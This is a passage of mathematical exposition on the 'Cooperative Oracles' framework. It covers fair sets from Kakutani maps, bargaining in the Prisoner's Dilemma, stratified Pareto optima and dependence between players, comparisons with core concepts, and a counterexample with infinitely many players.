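If players could submit any set they liked, F might be empty. Suppose player 1 accepts only outcomes where player 2's probability of cooperating is at least 0.1 higher than player 1's, so that p ≤ q − 0.1. If player 2 always defects, q = 0 and no value of p is acceptable. If player 2 demands the same of player 1, no outcome satisfies both.

A fair set must therefore come from a Kakutani map. For each outcome r, player i's map fᵢ gives a nonempty, convex set of permitted strategies for player i. Writing rᵢ for player i's own strategy in r, the fair set is

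Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ is in fᵢ(r)}.

These are the outcomes where the map leaves the player's own strategy unchanged. For example, the map f₁(p, q) = min(p, q) gives the set p ≤ q, where p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 1 keeps p if it is no higher than q, and otherwise lowers it to q.

The condition guarantees that the player has a response it finds acceptable to whatever the others do. If the others' strategies are held constant, fᵢ is a Kakutani map on player i's own strategies, so it has a fixed point, which is an acceptable response. The player with the impossible demand can repair it by accepting p ≤ max(q − 0.1, 0), which lets the player defect when player 2 cooperates with probability 0.1 or less.

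Each player must have an acceptable response to everything the other might do, and those responses must vary without jumps. Suppose player 1 accepts only full cooperation when q is above ½, only full defection when q is below ½, and either of the two when q is exactly ½. Suppose player 2 accepts only q = 1 − p. If p = 1, then q = 0 and player 1 objects to cooperating. If p = 0, then q = 1 and player 1 objects to defecting. So no outcome is jointly fair. If player 1 also accepts every intermediate p at q = ½, its responses no longer jump, and (½, ½) is jointly fair.

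Felix Browder's 1960 theorem makes "without jumps" exact. If a continuous map depends on a parameter between 0 and 1, its fixed points include a connected piece that covers every value of the parameter (Solan and Solan, 2021, *Browder's Theorem with General Parameter Space*). Mas-Colell later extended this to a class of set-valued maps that includes Kakutani maps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the parameter is q, so player 1's fair set must contain a connected piece stretching from q = 0 to q = 1. The set with the jump has two separate pieces, and neither covers every q. The connected piece may double back in an S shape, so it doesn't have to be the graph of a continuous function of q.

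*Cooperative Oracles* defends the condition as what one would expect of agents that learn about each other through something like a reflective oracle. Such an oracle can't confirm that q is exactly ½, so an agent can't switch cleanly from one action to another at that point. The programs that query an oracle in the previous section have fair sets in this technical sense, whether or not their designers had fairness in mind. A matching player's fair set is the line p = q, and NicerBot's is the line p = ε + (1 − ε)q. A player that always chooses its best reply has the fair set p = 0.

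### Why the procedure always has something to choose

The proof uses Kakutani's theorem once and then maximises the players' utilities one after another.

1. Combine the players' maps into a single map f, which permits a list of strategies if each player's own map permits that player's part of it. This is a Kakutani map on the set of all outcomes, which is compact and convex, so it has a fixed point. An outcome is a fixed point of f exactly when it lies in every player's fair set. F is therefore nonempty.
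2. Suppose a sequence of outcomes in F approaches a limit. Each outcome in the sequence is among its own permitted responses, so by the closed graph condition the limit is too. F therefore contains all its limits, and since probabilities are bounded, F is compact.
3. A continuous function reaches a maximum on any nonempty compact set. Let S₁ be the set of outcomes in F where U1 is as large as possible. Let S₂ be the set of outcomes in S₁ where U2 is as large as possible, and continue through all n players. Each of these sets is nonempty and compact, so Sₙ contains at least one outcome r.
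4. Suppose some other outcome r′ in F leaves nobody worse off than r. U1 is already at its maximum at r, so r′ must give player 1 the same utility, which puts r′ in S₁. Within S₁, U2 is at its maximum at r, so r′ must give player 2 the same utility as well. Repeating this for every player shows that r′ makes nobody better off, so r is Pareto optimal in F.

This order heavily favours player 1, but it matters only for the proof. The procedure may choose any Pareto optimum in F, including ones that no order of maximisation would produce.

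### Players who refuse to do worse than each other

In the simplest example, each player in the running Prisoner's Dilemma considers itself exploited if the other gets more utility. Player 1 therefore requires 2q − p ≥ 2p − q, which simplifies to p ≤ q, and player 2 requires q ≤ p. The jointly fair outcomes are those with p = q. Both players then get utility p, so the only Pareto optimum in F is (1, 1), where both always cooperate.

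With this fair set, player 1 also never gets less than the 0 it would get from mutual defection against any other opponent, because if p ≤ q, then U1 = 2q − p is at least q. Against a constant defector, the only jointly fair outcome is (0, 0), whereas NicerBot loses ε.

In the comments on *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant explained that the work began as an attempt to improve on NicerBot or prove that nobody could. The aim was an agent that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and is never exploited on average, even by ε. In the running game, no fair set gives a player both properties. The player must accept some response to a constant defector, and only p = 0 loses no utility, so an unexploitable player's fair set must include (0, 0). A copy of the player accepts (0, 0) for the same reason, which makes mutual defection jointly fair. If unexploitable players respond only to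 each other's probabilities, something else has to select (1, 1), and in this procedure it is the Pareto step.

### Players who each want a little more

In a second example, each player thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. From player 1's point of view, the fair outcome is (0.9, 1), which gives player 1 a utility of 1.1 and player 2 a utility of 0.8. Player 1 also wants to make sure that player 2 can't do better by holding out for something else. For each unit by which player 1 falls short of 1.1, it therefore requires player 2 to fall at least 0.1 units short of 0.8:

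0.8 − U2 ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U1).

Substituting the two utility functions gives

0.8 − 2p + q ≥ 0.11 − 0.2q + 0.1p,

and collecting terms gives 2.1p ≤ 0.69 + 1.2q, or

p ≤ (23 + 40q)/70.

Player 2's requirement is the same with p and q swapped, q ≤ (23 + 40p)/70. Both right-hand sides stay between 0 and 1, so these are valid fair sets. Player 1's set comes from the map that takes the smaller of p and (23 + 40q)/70.

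On a graph with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, F is a kite. Two of its sides run along the axes from the origin, and the other two are the players' limits, which meet on the diagonal. The corners are:

| Corner (p, q) | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (23/70, 0) | −0.33 | 0.66 |
| (23/30, 23/30) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| (0, 23/70) | 0.66 | −0.33 |

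At the tip, p = q, so either limit gives 70p = 23 + 40p and p = 23/30. The tip is the only Pareto optimum in F. Player 1's requirement is equivalent to U2 ≤ 0.69 + 0.1 × U1, and player 2's to U1 ≤ 0.69 + 0.1 × U2. Together, they imply that neither utility can exceed 0.759/0.99 = 23/30, which is what both players get at the tip.

Both players would have got 1 if they had agreed on equal cooperation. Player 2 would also have got 0.8 by agreeing to player 1's split, so its own demand costs it about 0.03. How much they lose depends on the penalty rate, which was 0.1 in the example. If both players use the rate k, each ends up with (0.8 − 1.1k)/(1 − k):

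| Penalty rate k | Player 1 accepts | Each player's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p ≤ 0.4 + 0.5q | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | p ≤ (23 + 40q)/70 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | p ≤ 0.1 + 0.8q | 0.50 |
| 8/11 | p ≤ 0.9q | 0 |

At a rate of 8/11, about 0.73, the only jointly fair outcome is mutual defection. The proof guarantees that F contains at least one outcome, but that outcome may be no better for the players than not bargaining. At higher rates, player 1 has no response to an opponent that always defects that the formula counts as acceptable, so the formula no longer defines a valid fair set.

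The original rate of 0.1 has the opposite weakness. If player 2 always defects, player 1 still accepts any p up to 23/70. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal in F, so the procedure may leave player 1 with −0.33. The penalty formula compares each outcome with the split player 1 considers fair, and at (23/70, 0) player 2 gets less than 0.8. The formula omits another part of Yudkowsky's principle, which protects an agent from falling below the Nash equilibrium while its opponent gains.

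Player 1 can add the missing protection by also requiring U1 ≥ 0, which means p ≤ 2q. The fair set is still valid, since it comes from the map that takes the smallest of p, 2q and (23 + 40q)/70. If both players do this, the side corners of the kite move to (0.46, 0.23) and (0.23, 0.46), but the tip and the agreement don't move.

### When several outcomes are equally efficient

In the earlier match between a player that accepts p ≤ q and a constant cooperator, every outcome with q = 1 is Pareto optimal in F, so the result depends on whose utility is maximised first. Maximising player 1's utility first, as in the proof, gives p = 0 and utilities of (2, −1), while maximising player 2's first gives p = 1 and utilities of (1, 1).

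Player 1 can't redraw its fair set to guarantee that it exploits the constant cooperator and still cooperate fully with a copy of itself. Full cooperation with a copy requires (1, 1) to be in its fair set, but then (1, 1) is also jointly fair and Pareto optimal against the constant cooperator, so the procedure may choose it. PrudentBot avoids this because it also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, whereas a fair set in this game refers only to what the two players do to each other.

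A commenter on *Cooperative Oracles* suggested settling such cases by repeating the procedure. The Pareto optima from one round would become the only options in the next, and the players would apply their ideas of fairness again until the set stopped shrinking. Garrabrant replied that this fails because each player can choose its strategy independently in the original set of outcomes, so it can rule out an outcome it objects to through its own actions. It can't do this once the options are restricted to the Pareto frontier.

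For example, suppose the first round leaves the entire frontier of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where p = 1 or q = 1. In the second round, player 1 accepts only p ≤ 0.9q and player 2 accepts only q ≤ 0.9p. On the original square these are valid fair sets, and both players accept (0, 0). On the frontier, player 1 accepts only outcomes with q = 1 and p at most 0.9, while player 2 accepts only outcomes with p = 1 and q at most 0.9, so no outcome is acceptable to both. Player 1 could respond to (1, 0.9) by lowering p to 0.81, but the result would be off the frontier. The frontier also isn't convex, since the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), which is inefficient. Kakutani's theorem therefore can't guarantee a jointly fair outcome there.

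Another commenter asked whether the procedure could handle degrees of fairness. A player can build a penalty into the edge of its fair set, as in the kite example, but each outcome is still either acceptable or not. A player can't mark an acceptable outcome as slightly unfair and to be avoided if possible. Garrabrant didn't see how to add this. The closest idea was to let players choose randomly between several fair sets, which didn't seem to have any benefit.

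### Choosing a fair set

In standard cooperative game theory, players need a rule they all accept for dividing the gains, such as the Nash bargaining solution. *Cooperative Oracles* instead has each player specify only what is fair to itself. Garrabrant calls the question of how a player should decide this "still wide open".

The economics paper *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) studies a similar mechanism. Each player submits a function that gives how much it will contribute for each combination of the others' contributions, and this amount must never fall as the others contribute more. The mechanism then selects the largest contributions that all the functions allow. If contributing more means cooperating more often, the limits in the first two Prisoner's Dilemma examples are functions of this kind, and the mechanism selects the same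 outcomes, (1, 1) and (23/30, 23/30). When one player is the constant cooperator, the mechanism selects (1, 1), because it always selects the largest contributions allowed.

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose that countries write such functions into their own laws, and note that the resulting equilibria can be read as program equilibria. In their example, country A offers to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon for every 2 cut globally, up to 10 a year. Three other countries each offer to cut 8 if the global total reaches 30. The offers are compatible when A cuts 10 and the others cut 8 each, so those cuts become binding without a treaty.

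Choosing the function is a strategic problem too. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* proves that any contributions that leave nobody worse off than the default can arise in a Nash equilibrium between players who choose their functions. In the running game, that includes every (p, q) where neither utility is negative, the same range that Tennenholtz's programs can sustain. For instance, player 2 could offer to cooperate with probability 0.6 if player 1 always cooperates, and not to cooperate otherwise. Player 1's best reply is to accept and get 0.2. A player that never accepts anything outside its fair set may still have an incentive to submit a fair set that gives in to a stubborn opponent.

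The range is smaller if the functions must also withstand joint deviations by groups of players. The surviving outcomes form the core, where no group could make all its members better off by acting together while everyone else returned to the default. With two players, this removes only the inefficient outcomes, so the core of the running game still extends from (1, ½) through (1, 1) to (½, 1). With more players, it can also rule out some lopsided divisions. In an example with three firms that profit by jointly restricting output, efficiency requires total cuts of 0.75. In one Nash equilibrium, one firm cuts nothing and the others cut 0.375 each. In the core, every firm must cut at least 3/32 (about 0.09), because otherwise the other two would do better on their own.

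Players might also arrive at their terms gradually. The same paper describes simulations in which three countries took turns revising their functions. Each country chose its favourite outcome among those the others' functions allowed, then offered terms that would leave it no worse off than that outcome would. Almost all of the 100 simulations came close to the core within 30 rounds, but they ended at points spread across it, so chance largely determined which countries bore the burden of the cuts.

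In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026), each player can make two conditional offers per round. One can preserve the current agreement while the other proposes a better one, and players make only offers that can't leave them worse off. Oechssler proves that this process reaches a Pareto optimum even if some players don't care what the others contribute and nobody else knows this. When several agreements are possible in a round, the mechanism picks one at random, so players with the same preferences can end up with different divisions.

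## Why does Pareto efficiency fail when spectators have preferences, and what replaces it?

The bargaining procedure in *Cooperative Oracles* picks a Pareto optimum from the outcomes that every player considers fair, so its result depends on who counts as a player. If one player only watches the game and dislikes what the others want, every jointly fair outcome can be Pareto optimal, including those in which the others gain nothing.

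### A spectator who wants the players to fail

Take the running Prisoner's Dilemma, with U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q, and suppose again that neither player will cooperate more often than the other, so the jointly fair outcomes are those with p = q. *Cooperative Oracles* adds a third player, who has no actions but has the utility function

U3 = −U1 − U2 = −(p + q).

A jailer who wants both prisoners to serve as long as possible would have preferences like these. Player 3 can only do nothing, so its fair set must contain every outcome, and the jointly fair outcomes stay the same.

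At p = q = t, the three utilities are (t, t, −2t). Raising t hurts player 3 and lowering it hurts players 1 and 2, so every t from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, and the procedure may choose mutual defection. Every other pair (p, q), including those outside the fair sets, is also Pareto optimal, because the three utilities always add up to 0 and so nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

It doesn't matter how strongly the spectator feels. Dividing U3 by a million would change nothing, because a Pareto improvement must leave nobody worse off by any amount.

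The problem is worse if every program counts as a player, as it does when one reflective oracle serves all of them. *Cooperative Oracles* gives each program a utility function, which could be a comment in its source code. For every program there is then another with the opposite utility function. Any change that benefits one program harms its opposite, so no outcome is a Pareto improvement on another, and every outcome is Pareto optimal.

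The definition has to depend on whether a player's actions matter to the others. Ignoring only the players who have no actions wouldn't be enough, because player 3 could have a lamp to switch on and off that nobody else cares about, and it would still be a spectator.

### Who depends on whom

In the revised procedure, each player i submits a dependence set Dᵢ along with its utility function and fair set. Dᵢ is a list of players. It must include every player whose actions player i's utility function refers to, and every player whose actions can change whether an outcome is in player i's fair set. For programs that use an oracle, the list contains the programs they may ask the oracle about.

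Dependence is transitive, so if player 4 depends on player 3 and player 3 depends on player 1, then player 4 depends on player 1. Every player also counts as depending on itself. In the example, players 1 and 2 depend on each other because each one's utility refers to both p and q. Player 3 depends on both of them, but neither depends on player 3.

*Cooperative Oracles* writes i ≺ j when j depends on i, so the players that others depend on come lower in the order. A 2018 continuation of the series reverses this definition but still explains the symbol as if it had its original meaning, describing the lowest players as those whose strategies and utilities refer only to each other. That description fits players 1 and 2, who are lowest under the original definition. The reversed definition would make the spectator lowest, since nobody depends on it.

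### Stratified Pareto improvements

An outcome r′ is a stratified Pareto improvement on r for player i if it meets three conditions:

- Gain: Uᵢ(r′) > Uᵢ(r).
- No harm: Uⱼ(r′) ≥ Uⱼ(r) for every player j that i depends on.
- No interference: r′ₖ = rₖ for every player k that doesn't depend on i, so these players keep their strategies.

An outcome in F, the set of jointly fair outcomes, is stratified Pareto optimal for player i if F contains no stratified Pareto improvement on it for that player. An outcome that is stratified Pareto optimal for every player is a stratified Pareto optimum (SPO). The revised procedure chooses an SPO in F.

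The conditions treat another player j differently depending on how it is related to player i:

| Relation between i and j | Can j's strategy change? | Can j end up worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Each depends on the other | yes | no |
| Only i depends on j | no | no |
| Only j depends on i | yes | yes |
| Neither depends on the other | no | no |

If j doesn't depend on i, then neither does any player that j depends on, since j would otherwise depend on i through them. These players all keep their strategies, so j's utility can't change. The no-harm condition therefore only makes a difference for players who depend on i and whom i depends on. For the same reason, improving the outcome of one game can't affect an unrelated game between other players.

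In a stratified Pareto improvement for player i, the only players who can lose are those who depend on i and whom i does not depend on. The spectator depends on players 1 and 2, but they do not depend on it. Moving from p = q = t, with t below 1, to p = q = 1 raises both U1 and U2 from t to 1. This is a stratified Pareto improvement for both players even though the spectator loses, so no outcome p = q = t with t below 1 is an SPO.

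At (1, 1), players 1 and 2 have the highest utility available in F. Player 3 would prefer a lower t, but players 1 and 2 don't depend on player 3, so they must keep their strategies. A lower t would also reduce their utility, which the no-harm condition forbids. Full cooperation is therefore the only SPO.

Reversing the order would make mutual defection, the outcome player 3 prefers, the only SPO. Raising t would violate the no-harm condition, because that condition would protect the players who depend on players 1 and 2. Lowering t would be an improvement for player 3, because the conditions would no longer protect the players it depends on or hold their strategies fixed.

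The definition also leaves out spectators who deserve more sympathy than the jailer. If players 1 and 2 were factories, their cooperation might pollute a village that couldn't affect either of them. The village's losses would count only if one of the factories cared about those losses.

### Are these just stricter Pareto improvements?

A commenter on the 2018 continuation objected that every stratified Pareto improvement is also an ordinary one. If so, fewer changes would count as improvements under the new definition and more outcomes would count as optimal, although the definition is meant to rule more outcomes out. The commenter suggested dropping the no-interference condition.

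The no-harm and no-interference conditions together don't prevent the spectator from losing, although the objection assumes that they protect everyone else. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a stratified Pareto improvement for player 1, but player 3 loses two units of utility, so it isn't an ordinary Pareto improvement. A reader who relied on the reversed definition of the order could easily miss this.

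The commenter was right that the no-interference condition rules out some ordinary Pareto improvements. The stratified definition prevents spectators from vetoing an outcome, but it also prevents their preferences from breaking ties. Suppose player A is indifferent between choosing left and right, while a spectator B prefers left. Moving from right to left is an ordinary Pareto improvement but not a stratified one, because A doesn't depend on B and so must keep its strategy. Right is therefore an SPO even though it isn't Pareto optimal.

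If we dropped the condition, an SPO might not exist. With a second spectator, C, who prefers right, moving from right to left would be an improvement for B, since A loses nothing and B doesn't depend on C. Moving back would be an improvement for C for the same reason, so neither outcome would be optimal for everyone. With the condition in place, both are SPOs.

### Settling the game from the bottom up

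With finitely many players, F always contains an SPO. The proof puts two players in the same group if each depends on the other, then settles one group at a time.

1. Dependence between groups can't run in a circle, because the groups in the circle would all depend on each other and would be one group. Since there are finitely many groups, at least one depends on nobody outside itself.
2. The utilities and fair sets in that group refer only to its own members, so it plays a self-contained game. By the proof in the previous section, this game has at least one jointly fair outcome that is Pareto optimal for the group. Choose one and fix the members' strategies.
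3. Treat these strategies as constants and remove the group. The remaining players' utilities are still continuous, and their fair sets still come from Kakutani maps, so at least one remaining group now plays a self-contained game. Repeat until every group has its strategies.
4. The result, r, lies in every player's fair set. Suppose F contained a stratified Pareto improvement r′ on r for some player i. The players outside i's group that i depends on don't depend on i, so they would keep their strategies. Within the group, i would gain and nobody would lose. But the group had a Pareto optimum given those same outside strategies, so r′ can't exist.

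Every SPO can arise in this way. Suppose a group could do better while the players it depends on kept their strategies. The group could then switch, and by Kakutani's theorem the players who depend on the group would have new jointly fair responses. The switch would be a stratified Pareto improvement for some member of the group, so the original outcome would not be an SPO.

It also follows that no outcome in F can make every player strictly better off than an SPO does. Such an outcome would be better for everyone in a group that depends on nobody else, but an SPO is already Pareto optimal for that group. When all the players depend on each other, there is only one group, and the SPOs are the ordinary Pareto optima in F.

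The revised procedure doesn't help with divisions inside a group. In the earlier match between a player who accepts p ≤ q and a constant cooperator, the cooperator's utility refers to the other player even though its strategy doesn't, so the two players still form one group and every p is an SPO.

### A game on two levels

To illustrate the proof, suppose players 1 and 2 play the running game and accept only outcomes with p = q = t. Players 3 and 4 play a separate Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with probabilities x and y. Their utilities are U3 = 2y − x and U4 = 2x − y.

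Player 4 accepts any outcome with y ≤ x. Player 3 requires x ≤ y and x ≤ 1 − p/2, so the most it will cooperate falls as player 1 cooperates more. Player 3's fair set is valid because it comes from the map that takes the smallest of x, y and 1 − p/2. The jointly fair outcomes have p = q = t and x = y = s, with s ≤ 1 − t/2.

Player 3's fair set refers to p, so player 3 depends on player 1, and player 4 depends on player 1 through player 3. Players 1 and 2 depend only on each other, so they settle first, on t = 1. Player 3's limit is then ½, and players 3 and 4 settle on s = ½. The utilities are (1, 1, ½, ½).

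Ordinary Pareto optimality allows much more:

| t | s | Utilities of players 1 and 2 | Utilities of players 3 and 4 | Pareto optimal in F | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| ½ | ¾ | ½ | ¾ | yes | no |
| 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | yes | yes |
| 1 | ¼ | 1 | ¼ | no | no |

This example also shows why players who depend on i must be free to change their strategies. At t = 0 and s = 1, any increase in t makes x = 1 unacceptable to player 3. If players 3 and 4 had to keep their strategies, players 1 and 2 would be stuck at mutual defection, because no outcome in which they cooperate more would be jointly fair. When players 3 and 4 can change their strategies too, moving to t = 1 and s = ½ is a stratified Pareto improvement for players 1 and 2.

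Players 1 and 2 have absolute priority. If player 3's limit were 1 − p instead of 1 − p/2, players 3 and 4 would end up with 0, even if players 1 and 2 gained only a millionth as much from cooperating.

Players 3 and 4 would have a say if they could reward player 1 for defecting. Player 1's utility would then depend on the reward, so all four players would form one group, and every ordinary Pareto optimum in F would be an SPO. A player with no say can therefore gain a veto as soon as another player it depends on has a reason to care about its actions.

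### Could coalitions replace dependence?

A commenter on *Cooperative Oracles* suggested accepting an outcome if no group of players could guarantee itself a better result whatever everyone else did. Another commenter pointed out that this is essentially the core. In the version of the core described earlier, for conditional commitments, outsiders return to a default. *On Existence of alpha-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players* (Song and Guo, 2022) defines a version called the α-core, which contains the outcomes that no coalition blocks. A coalition blocks an outcome if it has a joint strategy that gives each member strictly more than that outcome, whatever the other players do.

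The hostile spectator also has no effect on the α-core. Players 1 and 2 can together block any outcome with p and q both below 1, since the spectator can't stop them from cooperating more, and either alone can block any outcome that gives it less than 0. This leaves the two-player core from the previous section.

If players 1 and 2 accepted every outcome as fair, the SPOs would also include (1, 0), where player 1 gets −1. Every outcome in the α-core gives each player at least the payoff they can guarantee themselves, but the stratified procedure relies on the fair sets to ensure this. However, the α-core still includes (1, ½), where player 1 gains nothing from cooperating and player 2 gets 1.5. The fair sets in the running example exclude this outcome.

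What a coalition should expect is less clear when outsiders can affect its payoff. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, note that the worst-case version, the α-core, makes coalitions plan even for responses that outsiders would never rationally choose. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and player 3 is indifferent to p and q but can lower the other players' utilities by 2 each, which lowers its own by 5. Players 1 and 2 can't guarantee any gain by moving to (1, 1), because player 3 might reduce their payoffs to −1 each. Mutual defection is therefore in the α-core.

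Gutierrez and colleagues also define a version in which a coalition needs to consider only credible responses, meaning those that leave the outsiders no worse off than before. Player 3's attack isn't credible, so players 1 and 2 can now block mutual defection. The stratified procedure, with fair sets that require p = q, reaches the same result. Player 3 depends on nobody, so it settles first and chooses not to attack, and players 1 and 2 then cooperate fully.

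*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) examines coalitions among agents whose decisions are correlated. The α-core is defined by assuming that outsiders respond in the worst way for a coalition that leaves. This makes blocking as hard as possible, so the α-core is the largest core. The paper shows that the α-core may still exclude the Nash bargaining solution, even when it contains other outcomes. So some players can have a reason to leave an agreement that is efficient and treats the players symmetrically.

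The core may also be empty. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example with three players who can share what they earn. A player alone earns nothing, any two together earn ¾, and all three together earn 1. Any pair will leave unless its members together receive at least ¾. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts every player twice, so the three players would need at least 9/8 in total, but they have only 1.

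Song and Guo give a new proof of Herbert Scarf's 1971 theorem that the α-core contains at least one outcome if there are finitely many players, their strategy sets are compact and convex, and their utilities are continuous and quasi-concave. A utility is quasi-concave if no outcome on the straight line between two others is worse than both. The running game meets these conditions because its utilities are linear.

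The stag hunt has an α-core, which contains (4, 4), but Scarf's theorem doesn't guarantee it because the theorem requires each player's payoff to be quasi-concave in the players' joint strategy. In the stag hunt, both players get 4 when both hunt stag and 3 when neither does, but only 2.5 at the midpoint, where each independently hunts stag half the time. Quasi-concavity would require at least 3 there.

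SPOs exist without any such restriction because they require less. In the three-player sharing example, if the players all depend on each other and accept every division, any division of the full 1 is an SPO, even though some pair could always do better alone.

### A gift of 10⁻¹⁰

The strongest objection to SPOs comes from another commenter on *Cooperative Oracles*, who gave the spectator a tiny amount of influence. Player 3 must now hand 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to either player 1 or player 2, and it chooses which. If it gives the amount to player 1 with probability z, the utilities are

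U1 = 2q − p + 10⁻¹⁰z,
U2 = 2p − q + 10⁻¹⁰(1 − z),
U3 = −U1 − U2.

Players 1 and 2 now depend on player 3, so all three form one group. The no-harm condition protects player 3, and since the utilities still add up to 0, no improvement is possible. Every outcome with p = q is an SPO again, including mutual defection. Yet players 1 and 2 would each gain 1 by going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is ten billion times as much as player 3 can change either player's utility.

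Garrabrant agreed with the objection and called better notions of dependence the most interesting direction for future work, but had not found a way to deal with the problem. The plan for the unfinished series included an instalment called "Alternate Notions of Dependency".

The objection is serious because tiny influences are common. If almost everyone can affect almost everyone else a little, then almost everyone belongs to one group, and stratified Pareto optimality hardly differs from ordinary Pareto optimality.

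The α-core handles this example well because players 1 and 2 can guarantee themselves at least 1 each by cooperating fully, whatever player 3 does. When p = q = t, neither gets more than t + 10⁻¹⁰, so they block every such outcome with t below 1 − 10⁻¹⁰.

Players 1 and 2 could also avoid the problem by submitting utility functions that leave out the gift. They would then no longer depend on player 3, and the procedure would choose (1, 1). Each would lose at most 10⁻¹⁰ in utility, but both would have to leave out the gift. If only player 1 did, player 1 would still depend on player 3 through player 2.

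### Measuring influence by degrees

A commenter proposed measuring how much player i depends on player j by the largest swing in i's utility that j can cause,

max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ,

where the maximum and minimum are taken over j's actions. In the example, player 2 can change U1 by 2, while player 3 can change it by only 10⁻¹⁰. *Lipschitz Games* (2011) uses a similar measure, a number δ such that no player can change another's payoff by more than δ by switching strategy. The paper proves that games with many players have approximate equilibria without randomisation if δ is small enough for the number of players.

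The simplest way to use the swing would be to ignore any dependence below a threshold. Part of the existence proof would still hold. Suppose the players in a group ignore outsiders who can together change any member's utility by at most δ, and that these outsiders don't affect the members' fair sets. The group chooses a Pareto optimum for some assumed behaviour of the outsiders. If the outsiders behave differently, each member's gain from any alternative changes by at most 2δ, so no alternative can give every member a gain of more than 2δ. In the gift example this bound is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and players 1 and 2 would cooperate fully.

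But a threshold has to account for the scale of a player's utilities, because doubling all of player 1's utilities doubles every swing in them without changing what player 1 wants. Dividing each swing by the full range of the player's utility would correct for scale. Without the gift, U1 runs from −1 to 2, so player 2's swing is two thirds of the range.

Small influences can also add up. If ten billion spectators each had 10⁻¹⁰ to give to player 1 or withhold, together they could change U1 by 1, as much as player 1 could gain from full cooperation. Assessing each spectator's influence separately would lead us to ignore them all. A graded measure would also have to decrease with each link in a chain of influence, so that a player who slightly affects someone who slightly affects player 1 doesn't count as much as player 2 does.

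The hardest influences to measure are those on strategies, because a fixed point can magnify them. Suppose player 2 matches player 1's probability of cooperating, while player 1 cooperates with probability

p = (1 − ε)q + εz,

where player 3 chooses z between 0 and 1. For any given q, player 3 can change player 1's response by at most ε, which could be 10⁻¹⁰. But since q = p, the equation becomes εp = εz, so p = q = z. Player 3 can bring about any outcome from mutual defection to full cooperation. NicerBot gets its full cooperation from the same effect, with z fixed at 1. A graded notion of dependence would therefore have to measure how much a player can change the set of jointly fair outcomes, as well as its direct effect on each of the others.

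Some other definitions of dependence have the same weakness as the original. *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, by Grossi and Turrini, defines it separately for each outcome. Player i depends on player j at an outcome if j's strategy there is the best one for i, given what everyone else does. At mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player depends on the other, while at mutual defection each depends only on itself. Players could trade favours where dependence forms a cycle, and coalitions can act only where such cycles exist. But player 1 still depends on player 3 under this definition when player 3 hands its 10⁻¹⁰ to player 1, because that is best for player 1.

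## What happens when there are infinitely many agents?

With finitely many players, a stratified Pareto optimum (SPO) always exists, because at least one group of players depends on nobody outside it and can settle first. With infinitely many players, every group may have to wait for another. *Cooperative Oracles* gives a game of this kind with no SPO and proposes a weaker concept that can always be satisfied.

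The infinite case matters because the series treats every program with access to a reflective oracle as a player, and there are infinitely many such programs. It is also easy to write programs that form an endless chain of dependence. For example, a program that takes a whole number as a parameter can query the oracle about a copy of itself with the next number, which queries the oracle about the copy after that, and so on. None of these programs has to run forever, because each makes only its own query.

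### One player for every integer

In the counterexample, the players are numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, with no first player. Player i outputs 1 with probability rᵢ, and its utility is simply Uᵢ = rᵢ. Its fair set contains the outcomes in which

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁/2 or rᵢ₋₁ = 0.

Each player therefore depends on the player before it, and through that player on everyone with a lower number.

The fair set has to come from a Kakutani map. If rᵢ₋₁ > 0, the map permits only the response rᵢ₋₁/2, and if rᵢ₋₁ = 0, it permits every response from 0 to 1. The graph is closed because the permitted response shrinks to 0 as rᵢ₋₁ does, and 0 is one of the responses permitted when rᵢ₋₁ = 0.

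The original post instead had player i keep its current rᵢ when rᵢ₋₁ = 0. A commenter pointed out that a map that gives a single response at every point must be continuous, and this one isn't. If rᵢ = 1 and rᵢ₋₁ shrinks to 0, the response shrinks to 0 but jumps to 1 at the limit. Allowing the whole interval when rᵢ₋₁ = 0 solves this problem and leaves the fair set unchanged.

A program with a reflective oracle can follow the corrected rule. Player i uses the oracle to check whether rᵢ₋₁, the probability that player i−1 outputs 1, is above 0. Player i then outputs 1 with probability rᵢ₋₁/2 if the answer is yes, and with certainty if the answer is no. When rᵢ₋₁ is exactly 0, the oracle may answer at random with any odds, so rᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1.

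The jointly fair outcomes are those in which either every player has probability 0, or there is a first player k with some probability c above 0, followed by players with c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on. This is because if one player's probability is above 0, the next player's is half of it, so every later player's is also above 0. Going backwards, the probability doubles at each step until it reaches a player whose predecessor has probability 0. It can't double forever, because it can't exceed 1.

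A stratified improvement for player i must leave all earlier players' strategies unchanged, since they don't depend on player i. This determines which of the outcomes are SPO for player i:

| Jointly fair outcome | SPO for player i? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starts before player i | yes | player i must output half of its predecessor's probability |
| Starts at player i with c = 1 | yes | player i already has the highest possible utility |
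| Starts at player i with c below 1 | no | player i could raise c to 1 |
| Starts after player i, or never | no | player i could output 1 |

Every jointly fair outcome can therefore be improved for some player. Suppose the chain starts at player 3 with probability 1. Player 2 gets 0 and could get 1. Player 3 would then have to drop to ½, and every later player's utility would also halve, but player 2 doesn't depend on any of them, so their losses don't count. The new outcome can be improved in the same way for player 1, then for player 0, and so on without end, with each improvement giving one player a gain of 1 and halving the utility of everyone after it.

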